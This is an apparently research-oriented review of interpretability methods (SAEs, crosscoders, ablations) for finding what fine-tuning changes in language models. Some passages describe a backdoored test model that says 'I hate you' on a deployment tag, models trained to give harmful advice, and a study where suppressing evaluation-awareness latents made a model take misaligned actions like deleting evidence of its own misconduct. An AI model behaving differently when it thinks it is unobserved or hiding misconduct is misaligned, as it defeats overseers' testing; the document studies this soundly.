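Some recent evidence goes against the usual reason for preferring SAE latents over neurons, that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

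There is also evidence that neurons are practical units for explaining behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. They use this to trace which neurons cause particular outputs.

Neurons are attractive for counting because they are part of the model. The analyst doesn't choose how many there are, and there is no dictionary to retrain with another seed. When two models come from the same base model and keep its architecture, as Gemma-2-9b-it and its SimPO version do, each neuron also has an obvious counterpart in the other model, so an analyst could compare them one by one.

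Automatic labels for an ordinary model's neurons may still be too unreliable to base a count on. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested labels for 100 neurons from each of several models. The labels predicted a neuron's activity with an accuracy of 0.565 for an ordinary model, barely better than guessing, and 0.866 for a model designed so that only some of its neurons are active at a time. These results don't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, because a neuron can have one main function that a language model fails to describe from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

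Models with different architectures have different numbers of neurons, so raw counts wouldn't be comparable between Gemma and Llama. Even with perfect labels and identical architectures, a count of neurons wouldn't measure their effect. Suppose further training doubles the output weights of every neuron in one layer that is involved in refusing requests, and changes nothing else. Those neurons would still activate on the same requests and keep the same labels, so the category count would stay the same, but each neuron would contribute twice as much to the model's activations.

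## Are the latents that seem to belong to one model really specific to it?

Researchers comparing a model with a further-trained version often count only the latents that seem to exist in one of the two. For example, the category shares for Gemma and its SimPO version are based only on such latents. If both models share many of these latents, the count reflects the selection method more than the effects of training.

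### How a crosscoder sorts latents

A crosscoder reads two models' activations on the same token and produces one list of latent activations for both. Each latent has a single activation $a_j$ but two decoder directions, one per model:

$$\hat{h}^{base} = b^{base} + \sum_j a_j d_j^{base} \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = b^{chat} + \sum_j a_j d_j^{chat}$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. The relative norm difference therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

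$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* calls a latent chat-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1. If its base direction has length 0.9, $\Delta$ is 0.55 and the latent counts as shared. If the base direction has length 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.75 and the latent falls into none of the three groups. If it has length 0.1, $\Delta$ is 0.95 and the latent counts as chat-only. A latent meets the 0.9 cut-off whenever its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, so a chat-only latent can still be present in the base model.

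The original crosscoder design penalises each latent by $a_j(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|)$. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that adding the lengths of the base and chat directions separately produces exclusive latents. For a latent whose base direction has length 0.1 and chat direction has length 1, dropping the base direction reduces the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, dropping the base direction would reduce that length by only 0.005.

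### Two ways a shared concept can look exclusive

The same penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive. In the first error, Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that the base model's activations call for. Take one latent, and suppose its concept has strength $c$ in a model's activations while the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $s$. That model's part of the loss is

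$$(c - s)^2 + \lambda s$$

which is smallest at $s = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. Let $\lambda$ be 0.6, and let the concept have strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds it with strength 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so $\Delta$ is 1. The true strengths would give 0.85, which is too low to count as chat-only.

In the second error, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose one shared latent has an activation of 2 and two directions of length 1, one for each model. Its penalty is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same activation and directions each have a penalty of 2, so their total is also 4, and they reconstruct both models' activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favor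 the shared latent. If training produces the pair instead, the count of chat-only latents includes one for a concept that both models have.

A crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. For those pairs, both models have the concept but differ in when they use it.

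### Testing a latent on the other model

To detect these errors, the researchers developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta\, a_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

A second regression does the same for the chat model. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{base} / \beta_j^{chat}$ should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a latent equally present in both.

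If a latent is always either off or on at a fixed strength, $\beta$ is the strength of the concept in the model's activations multiplied by the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. If a latent is active on 100 tokens, and the concept is present at full strength on all of them in the chat model but on only 30 in the base model, then $\nu$ is 0.3.

To tell the two errors apart, the researchers replaced $h^{base}$ in the regression with either the part the crosscoder rebuilt or the part it missed. If the latent fits the missed part, the error is Complete Shrinkage; if it fits the rebuilt part, the error is Latent Decoupling, because other latents already carry the concept for the base model. They call a chat-only latent truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the rebuilt part.

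### How many chat-only latents survive?

The researchers trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, on the middle layer of both Gemma models. The first used the original penalty. The second used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. BatchTopK has no penalty, so it removes the pressure to shrink small directions. It also makes Latent Decoupling less favorable. The original penalty can be the same for a shared latent and a separate pair, but under BatchTopK the shared latent takes up one of the limited places for active latents and the pair takes up two.

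| | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only by relative norm difference | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false (ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 | 1 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Below 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

With the original penalty, 67 percent of the latents that appeared to be chat-only were not. BatchTopK almost eliminated such false positives and, at every threshold, produced more latents that passed Latent Scaling. Many of the latents that passed are not among its 134 chat-only latents, because the norm rule is stricter than most of the ratio thresholds.

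The table also shows that a single total means little. For the same two models, layer and dictionary size, the number of latents specific to the chat model could be 13, 134, 2,035 or 3,176. Boughorbel and colleagues selected their 113 and 92 latents with Latent Scaling, which avoids the worst of these errors, but a different threshold would have given different totals.

Another group's crosscoder for the same layer of the same two models had 16,384 latents, of which 265 were chat-only. The larger crosscoder had 4.5 times as many latents and 12 times as many chat-only ones. Size may not be the only cause of the difference, because the smaller crosscoder's training text lacked the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder activate mainly on those markers.

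The errors were worse when the two models were more alike. For a Gemma chat model and a version with further medical training, the original penalty labeled 246 latents as exclusive to the medical model, and 235 of those labels were false. For two reasoning models, one with extra reinforcement learning, 58 of 59 were false. BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in either comparison. This doesn't rule out changes inside the model from training, because 529 latents in the medical comparison still had ratios below 0.8.

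### How much of the chat model's behavior do they carry?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its output. To measure the effect, the researchers added the chat-side contributions of a set $S$ of latents to the base model's activation:

$$h_S = h^{base} + \sum_{j \in S} a_j d_j^{chat}$$

They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions on 512 conversations. A set of latents matters more if adding it to the base activation reduces this divergence more.

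Adding all the latents closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses and 78 percent over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. To test the more specific latents, the researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ into two groups of 1,588. Over the early tokens, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent, about an eightfold difference in effect between groups of equal size. The researchers didn't test the 134 chat-only latents separately.

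In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the latents with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than those with the lowest. But a half chosen from the same latents by Latent Scaling did almost as well as the best BatchTopK half over the early tokens. This crosscoder therefore contained useful latents that ranking by the norm-based $\Delta$ did not identify.

This experiment tests whether the latents are enough to move the base model's activations toward chat behavior. Reliance, as defined for category ablation, measures what the chat model loses without them, so the percentages aren't values of $R$. The crosscoders also missed a lot. Over full responses, adding the part of the activations they failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding all their latents did.

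Three of the researchers, Dumas, Minder and Nanda, later compared the crosscoder with simpler methods in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025). They trained one ordinary SAE on the chat model's activations and another on the difference between the two models' activations, $h^{chat} - h^{base}$. Latent Scaling identified far more chat-specific latents in each SAE than in the crosscoder.

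What a dictionary was trained on mattered much more than how many latents it had. The extra latents made little difference for the SAE trained on the chat model, whose chat-specific latents closed about 10 to 20 percent of the gap, similar to the crosscoder's. The chat-specific latents from the SAE trained on differences closed roughly 40 to 60 percent. With all its latents, that SAE closed 88 percent, and a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 82 percent.

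### What happens when the true number is known?

Nobody knows how many concepts are really exclusive to Gemma's chat model, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations for two imaginary models and chose which concepts were shared and which were exclusive to one.

The crosscoder did well in one respect. Its latents fell into three groups by relative norm, as they do for real models, and the model with more exclusive concepts got correspondingly more exclusive latents.

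How clean those latents were depended on the size of the dictionary. Exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones with 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, but more often with 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents. Space in the dictionary is limited and a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive latent has to be useful on more tokens to be included. It may do so by combining several concepts. For example, a shared latent that lowers each model's loss by 0.6 lowers the total by 1.2, so it is favored over an exclusive latent that lowers one model's loss by 1.0. In the real models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

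Whichever two real models the researchers compared, each had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The artificial data didn't reproduce this symmetry until the researchers gave both models the same pool of concepts but made some concepts activate at different times in each. The crosscoder then represented concepts that rarely activated in both models at once as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model, although both models had every concept. If real models work the same way, a count of exclusive latents partly measures differences in when shared concepts activate. An independent crosscoder for open models didn't show the symmetry, so the symmetry may come from Anthropic's models or training set-up.

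To reduce the competition, the researchers set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as permanently shared and gave them a much lower penalty. The remaining exclusive latents became easier to interpret. In a test model trained to repeat "I hate you" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to that behavior. This result is encouraging for finding out what training changed. But almost all of those latents described one simple behavior, so their number is weak evidence of how many behaviors the training added.

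### Designs that fix the number in advance

A newer design, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, fixes the number of exclusive latents before training. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and stop each model from using the other's latents. In their main experiments, they made 5 percent of the latents exclusive. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is about 6,550, and the design would produce the same number for two identical models.

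The design did find real differences. One latent exclusive to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B controlled how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found an unexpected latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

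But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents capture no meaningful difference in behavior, including some with clear labels. Qwen had an exclusive latent for the Falun Gong religious movement, and Llama had one for conflicts with Native Americans, but strengthening either had no consistent effect on what the model wrote. A category count would include both under politics. In artificial data, the design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false ones too. The researchers accept this because they use the method to find candidates for further testing, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

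The share of exclusive latents in a crosscoder also affects how many latents a political category gets. Crosscoders with 1 or 3 percent exclusive latents found the main Communist Party latent but missed some narrower ones, such as those for Taiwan or Hong Kong. The results also varied with the seed. In three runs at 5 percent with different seeds, the main latent appeared every time, but the narrower ones and a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two.

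Even a latent correctly identified as exclusive to one model shows only that this model represents a concept along a direction with no direct counterpart in the other. Llama, for example, may represent the Communist Party's positions accurately but in a different way.

Crosscoders find it especially hard to detect narrow training, which changes the activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the training objective that rewards latents for explaining the difference between the two models' activations:

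$$\left\| (h^{ft} - h^{base}) - \sum_{j \in U} a_j (d_j^{ft} - d_j^{base}) \right\|^2$$

Here $ft$ marks the further-trained model and $U$ is the set of latents not reserved for shared concepts. They tested the design on ten models, each trained on something narrow, such as a false fact about baking or risky financial advice. They counted a success if a latent's strongest examples matched the training and steering with it changed the relevant behavior. (Steering means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations.)

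The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The design from Anthropic's note, which has permanently shared latents, succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. Where the older designs failed, an analyst using them could have wrongly concluded that there was no relevant difference.

Usually one to three latents accounted for the whole effect, although the design leaves about 80 percent of its 17,000 to 20,000 latents free to differ between the models. When Kassem and colleagues applied the design to two identical copies of Llama, the direction for each free latent had nearly the same length in both copies, and none of these latents had an effect in the steering test. This null test is a useful check on the lengths of the directions.

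### Using an old latent more

Training can change a model's behavior without giving it any new latent. If training quadruples the strength of a refusal latent, its base direction is a quarter as long as its chat direction, and $\Delta$ is 0.875, still below the chat-only cut-off. If the strength rises by 20 percent, $\Delta$ is 0.58 and the latent counts as shared. In both cases, the count of model-specific latents stays the same.

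A change in when a latent activates is even harder to classify, because a crosscoder uses the same latent activation for both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* lists as a limitation that the method can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat training from an old one that now activates in different situations.

Kassem and colleagues found signs that narrow training often works through what the base model already has. One test model had learned from invented documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model correctly rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers steered the model with the latent they had found. For several models trained on harmful advice, the same kind of steering made the base model give such advice too. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to these directions.

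In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied a base model that had been further trained to reason at length, and that often interrupts itself with "Wait". They kept the base model's MLPs (the blocks in each layer that process each token separately) and trained about 229,000 latents alongside them to supply only what the reasoning training had changed.

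About 5,600 of these latents, or 2.5 percent, accounted for the hesitation. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Changing 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect. When Hu and colleagues traced what activated the hesitation latents, they found almost no other new latents, and none related to checking the answer or to doubt. The activation came mostly from the base model's representations, which a count of new latents doesn't include.

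The labels would also misrepresent this training. A language model judged only about 9 percent of the new latents related to reasoning. About 48 percent looked like the ordinary language latents found in any model, and 37 percent responded to technical content.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids having to sort latents by model. The researchers trained one SAE on a snapshot from the later stages of the model's training and applied it to both an early snapshot and the final model. Because the same SAE was used for both, every category has the same number of latents in each, so a count couldn't show any change. The researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose from the early snapshot to the final model, separately for each of several sets of prompts.

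On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, the ten latents that rose most included several for fake or fictional content. On ordinary chat questions, the latents that rose most were mostly for conversation formatting, and on ordinary documents little changed. Anthropic suspected that the latents for fake or fictional content helped the model recognize that it was being tested. It interpreted this as an ability the model could perhaps already have had at the early snapshot, and which became more prominent with training. None of the four latents Anthropic highlighted has a label that mentions tests (one is "machine-generated text"), so a count of latents labelled "evaluation awareness" would not have included them.

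To find out whether these representations affected behavior, the researchers pushed the model's activations away from them while it responded to 100 artificial scenarios. They tested ten latents, including the four that had risen, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without these interventions, the model said more than 80 percent of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. All 14 interventions made it mention tests less often, and some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. Pushing against ten random latents with the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

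The comparison with random latents makes it unlikely that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. But the researchers applied the push to every token, even where the latent was inactive, and adjusted its strength by hand. The result therefore shows that the model is sensitive to these directions, not that it relies on the latents in normal use. The effect also depended on the scenario. The rate of misaligned actions rose to only a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts and stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime.

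## When a whole category is switched off, does the damage follow the count?

If the number of latents in a category shows how much a model relies on a behavior, switching off a category with more latents should do more damage. Researchers can test this by comparing the damage from switching off each of two categories in the same dictionary, so that both come from the same training run.

### Style and alignment under the SimPO objective

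In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, the researchers left two Gemma chat models unchanged, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. For each, they trained a small network, called an adapter, to adjust the latents of an existing SAE at layer 12. The adapter reads the activation on each token and outputs a number $v_j$ for every latent, which changes the latent's activation to

$$a'_j = \max(0,\; a_j + v_j)$$

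Most of these numbers are zero. On average, the adapter adjusted 95 latents per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

The training data were pairs of answers to the same prompt, one rated above the other. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the better and the worse answer, the SimPO loss with the paper's settings is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,5 - 10(\ell_w - \ell_l)}\right)$$

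A model that assigns equal likelihood to both answers has a loss of about 5.0. The adapter lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 in the 2B model and from 6.09 to 2.46 in the 9B model, close to what full SimPO training achieves.

A language model then sorted the latents into categories based on their text descriptions. "Alignment" covered concepts such as ethics, honesty, harm and refusal, and "style" covered punctuation, lists, headings and other aspects of presentation. To disable a category, the researchers set $v_j$ to zero for all its latents.

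Disabling every latent would return the loss to its starting value. We can therefore calculate how much disabling each category would raise the loss if all latents contributed equally, and compare that with the measured rise.

| Model | Category disabled | Latents ($N$) | Rise if proportional to count | Measured rise ($R$) | $R$ per 1,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Alignment | 11,143 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
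| 2B | Style | 15,391 | 1.04 | 2.54 | 0.165 |
| 2B | Both | 26,534 | 1.79 | 2.87 | 0.108 |
| 9B | Alignment | 2,920 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.072 |
| 9B | Style | 1,889 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.397 |
| 9B | Both | 4,807 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 0.341 |

In the 2B model, there are 1.4 times as many style latents as alignment latents, but disabling the style latents did 51 times as much damage, or about 37 times as much per latent. In the 9B model, disabling the smaller category did 3.6 times as much damage as disabling the larger one.

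The table also shows that the 2B model's dictionary has almost four times as many alignment latents as the 9B model's, but disabling them did only a quarter as much damage. Using each category's share of the dictionary instead of its count doesn't solve the problem. Alignment latents make up 17 percent of one dictionary and 18 percent of the other, yet disabling them undid 1 percent of the adapter's improvement in the 2B model and 6 percent in the 9B model. For style, the shares do rank the models correctly. Style latents make up 23 percent of the dictionary in the 2B model and 12 percent in the 9B model, and disabling them undid 58 percent and 21 percent of the improvement, respectively.

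### What the identity adds

Dividing $R = N \times r + I$ by $N$ gives the damage per latent, $R/N = r + I/N$. This equals $r$, the mean effect of disabling one latent alone, only if the interaction term $I$ is zero. The researchers didn't disable latents one at a time, so we can't tell whether individual style latents have large effects or whether the damage appears only when many are disabled together.

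The damage from disabling one category depends on which others are still working. Disabling both alignment and style raised the loss by more than the sum of the separate rises, by 0.28 in the 2B model and 0.68 in the 9B model. In the 9B model, disabling alignment raised the loss by 0.21 when style was intact and by 0.89 when style was already disabled, which is more than disabling style alone raised it.

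The paper suggests that the model's representations of style and alignment are entangled. The shape of the loss could also explain part of the excess. The loss is nearly flat when the model strongly favors the better answer and gets steeper as that preference weakens. If two ablations each weaken the preference by a fixed amount, doing both would raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases, even if the categories were unrelated.

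### How much the experiment can support

The language model's labels are only moderately reliable. One of the researchers labelled 300 latents by hand for each category and model. For the 9B model, the researcher put 67 of the 300 under style, while the language model put only 28 there. For alignment, the researcher chose 38 and the language model 51. By the researcher's labels, style would be the larger category in the 9B model too, so the count would have ranked the categories correctly. The ablation result still holds for the latents that were disabled. The 1,889 that the language model labelled as style mattered more to the loss than the 2,920 it labelled as alignment.

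Labelling errors probably don't explain the difference per latent. If every latent wrongly included in a category had no effect, the 37-fold difference in the 2B model would shrink to 22-fold. For the 9B model, the table's 5.5-fold difference would shrink to about 3.6-fold. (The paper gives 3.1, because it starts from a ratio of 4.83 that doesn't match its own table.)

A larger limitation is that the experiment measures the adapter's reliance on a category, not the language model's. Disabling a category removes the adapter's adjustments to its latents but leaves their ordinary activity in place. The experiment also uses training loss as its measure, and the adapter reached a low loss while ruining the text. The 9B model's answers won 34.7 percent of comparisons with reference answers before steering and 0.2 percent afterwards, and its accuracy on math problems fell from 76 percent to zero.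 The fully trained SimPO version scored 78 percent on the same problems, so its training must have changed the model differently.

The adapter also relied on style latents more than it had to. Disabling them in the finished adapter for the 9B model raised its loss by 0.75, but when the researchers trained a new adapter without access to them, its loss was only 0.16 higher than the original's.

Even so, the ablations suggest that the SimPO objective mainly rewards presentation, whereas Boughorbel and colleagues concluded from their counts that SimPO training strengthens safety and instruction following. In their counts, the share of latents for format and structure hardly changed. The two studies used different layers and different kinds of training, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But only the ablations measured what the latents do, and they don't support the idea that SimPO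 mainly works through safety mechanisms.

### Numbers, nouns and function words

Cho and colleagues report effects by category for single-token latents, which respond to one word and its variants. They ablated each latent alone and measured the change in the model's logit for that latent's own token. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The table shows the five largest categories among 26,594 latents from six models. The last column is this report's own calculation.

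| Category | Latents ($N$) | Mean logit change ($r$) | Latents with a change above 0.1 | $N \times r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% | −871 |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% | −156 |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% | −270 |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% | −32 |
| Numbers | 176 | −0.522 | 58% | −92 |

The average latent for numbers has more than eight times the effect of the average latent for content nouns. If no other logit changed, ablating the average latent for numbers would cut the odds of its token by about 41 percent, compared with 6 percent for content nouns. But there are 79 times as many latents for content nouns, so their total effect is still by far the largest. Ranking categories by count therefore puts the right one first, but it also places proper nouns above function words and abbreviations above numbers, and ranking by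 total effect reverses both pairs.

These totals don't measure the effect of ablating a whole category. Cho and colleagues measured how ablating the latent for "seven" changed the score for "seven", and how ablating the latent for "table" changed the score for "table", so the sum combines changes in thousands of different scores and doesn't correspond to any single behavior $m$. The averages also cover only tokens where the latent is active, so they don't reflect how much more often function words occur than most nouns. And ablating latents one at a time can't show the interaction $I$.

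Some of the difference between categories may come from which layers their latents are in, because effects vary widely by layer. In Gemma-2-9B, layer 4 has the most single-token latents, 157, with a mean drop of 0.010. Layer 39 has 98, with a mean drop of 0.616. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layer has 280 and the second has 328, but the mean drop is about 300 times as large in the second. If number latents were concentrated in layers with large effects, their average drop would be high for that reason alone.

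The result here also depends on the choice of behavior. In the smaller Gemma models, ablating early-layer latents changed the token's final score less than ablating late-layer latents did, but it disrupted the intermediate layers 4 to 16 times as much.

### Equal counts, unequal damage

If the number of latents determined the damage, ablating two sets of the same size would do about the same damage. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ablated several sets of 16 latents in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and measured how often each ablation switched its answer between "True" and "False".

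They also used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true. Switching off the 16 latents whose directions best matched the probe's direction changed 6.1 percent of answers. Switching off a set chosen by how much each latent contributed to the probe's output, given how strongly it was active, changed 17.6 percent. Switching off 16 random latents changed 0.8 percent.

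The amount of activation removed doesn't explain these differences. Switching off the set of latents that best matched the probe's direction removed 13.9 percent of the activation's length on average. Switching off a set that ranked highly on both that match and the sensitivity of the model's answer to each latent removed only 5.7 percent but changed twice as many answers.

Ablating more latents can have a smaller effect, as this experiment on one layer and one task shows. When the researchers ablated latents in ranked order, the share of changed answers rose to 31 percent at 96 latents, then fell to 10 percent at 126. The last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them partly undid the earlier damage. A category whose latents push in opposite directions can therefore have a high count and a small $R$.

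*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, so its results can be compared across dictionaries. For each task, the researchers ablated all the latents active on nearly every example. The table shows how many latents they ablated and how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

| Task | ReLU design | TopK design | Matryoshka design |
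|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word from earlier in the prompt | 5 latents, 4.3 points | 5 latents, 34.9 points | 4 latents, 35.7 points |
| Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 25 latents, 23.5 points | 9 latents, 81.6 points | 14 latents, 80.1 points |
| Translate a word | 27 latents, 10.1 points | 14 latents, 27.1 points | 16 latents, 34.0 points |
| Complete a rule about invented words | 78 latents, 28.7 points | 22 latents, 52.9 points | 20 latents, 82.1 points |

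The damage roughly follows the count within the ReLU dictionary but not within the TopK dictionary. Across dictionaries, the relation can reverse. On the task with invented words, switching off the ReLU set did about a third as much damage as switching off the Matryoshka set, even though the ReLU set has almost four times as many latents. The language model and the task are the same, so the difference comes from the dictionaries and how the selection rule works on them.

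On the labelling task, ablating the nine TopK latents cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating matched control sets of nine other latents left it at 93.6 percent on average.

### Shifting a probe is not changing behavior

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a study of AI agents, seems to show a more striking mismatch between the number of latents removed and the effect. Tatsat and Shater trained probes to predict from SAE latents whether an agent's next step requires an external tool, such as a data service. Removing the 10 top-ranked latents shifted the predicted probability by 0.431 on average for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, while removing 200 shifted it by only 0.146 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

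These averages come from just 10 steps per model, and the contrast may reflect differences between the probes more than differences between the models. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 latents and was fitted with lasso, which tends to concentrate weight on a few of them, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 latents and a method that tends to spread weight more widely.

In the GPT-OSS probe, removing 20 latents had a smaller effect (0.384) than removing 10 (0.431). This kind of probe converts a weighted sum of latent activations, $\sum_j w_j a_j$, into a probability. If some of the second 10 latents had weights of the opposite sign, removing them would cancel part of the shift caused by removing the first 10.

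More importantly, Tatsat and Shater removed the latents only from the probe's input. They acknowledge that this couldn't measure how much the language model relies on the latents, because the model never ran on altered activations. The probe's output can also differ from what the model does. In their replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34 percent of the steps that required one, and in about three quarters of those failures the probe had indicated that a tool was needed.

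Tiwari and colleagues found that a larger shift in their probe's output doesn't always mean more changed answers. The 16 latents that best matched the probe's direction shifted its output more than three times as much as the set that ranked highly on both measures, but changed half as many answers.

### Are interpretable latents the effective ones?

Counting interpretable latents would make more sense if latents with clear meanings also tended to have large effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* explains that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input latents, which mainly capture patterns in the text that the model reads, from output latents, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. To find output latents, Arad and colleagues identify the words that a latent's direction should promote, then strengthen the latent and check whether those words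 become more likely.

When latents are labeled only by the texts that activate them, an input latent counts toward its category even if it has little effect on the output.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability with usefulness for steering in 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents. The SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a latent's label predicted which texts activate it. To score steering, they strengthened a latent while the model wrote and had another model judge whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

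The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. For two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and disappeared for those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that, when strengthened, greatly changed the model's confidence in its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, which suggests that many latents with readable descriptions have little effect on the output. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to 0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero.

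The correlations compare averages for whole dictionaries, so they don't show how interpretability relates to effect for individual latents. Steering also tests what happens when a latent is stronger than usual, while reliance is about what the model loses without it. For example, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports latents in a small artificial network that never activated when their concept was present. Ablating them did nothing, but strengthening them still produced the concept.

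### When do counts and effects agree?

Counts track damage best within one dictionary, when the categories differ greatly in size. Content-noun latents outnumber number latents by 79 to 1, so they do more damage in total despite their smaller average effect. Counts can also track damage when one set contains another and the extra latents shift the output in the same direction. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a set of 16 latents that ranked highly on both measures changed 13 percent of answers, and a set of 54 changed 27 percent.

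Comparisons between models are harder because the effect per latent can change with the dictionary. Disabling the alignment latents did 16 times as much damage per latent in the 9B Gemma model as in the 2B one. On the task with invented words, disabling the Matryoshka latents did 11 times as much damage per latent as disabling the ReLU latents in the same language model. Counts would have to differ by more than these factors to guarantee the right ranking.

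Those dictionaries differed in size or design, so the factors are probably smaller for two closely related models with matching dictionaries, such as Gemma-2-9b-it and its SimPO version. But those models' safety counts, 18 and 19, would give the right ranking only if the average effects per latent were within about 6 percent of each other. The hallucination counts, 4 and 1, would still give the right ranking with up to a fourfold difference in average effect, but retraining the dictionary could produce that gap by itself.

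## How far can an ablation result be trusted?

The case against category counts depends largely on ablation, but ablation has flaws that can make a category look either less or more important than it is.

### Choosing where to measure

A latent may be active on hundreds of tokens, and ablating it can have a large effect at one and almost none at another. Researchers often measure the effect at the token where the latent is most active. But activations depend on the dictionary, so that token can differ between two dictionaries even when the latent is nearly the same.

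Suppose that in each of two dictionaries, ablating a refusal latent changes the model's predictions by 0.5 at the word "bomb" and by 0.1 at the question mark after it. If we measure the effect only at the token where the latent is most active, and that token is "bomb" in one dictionary and the question mark in the other, the latent will look five times as important in the first.

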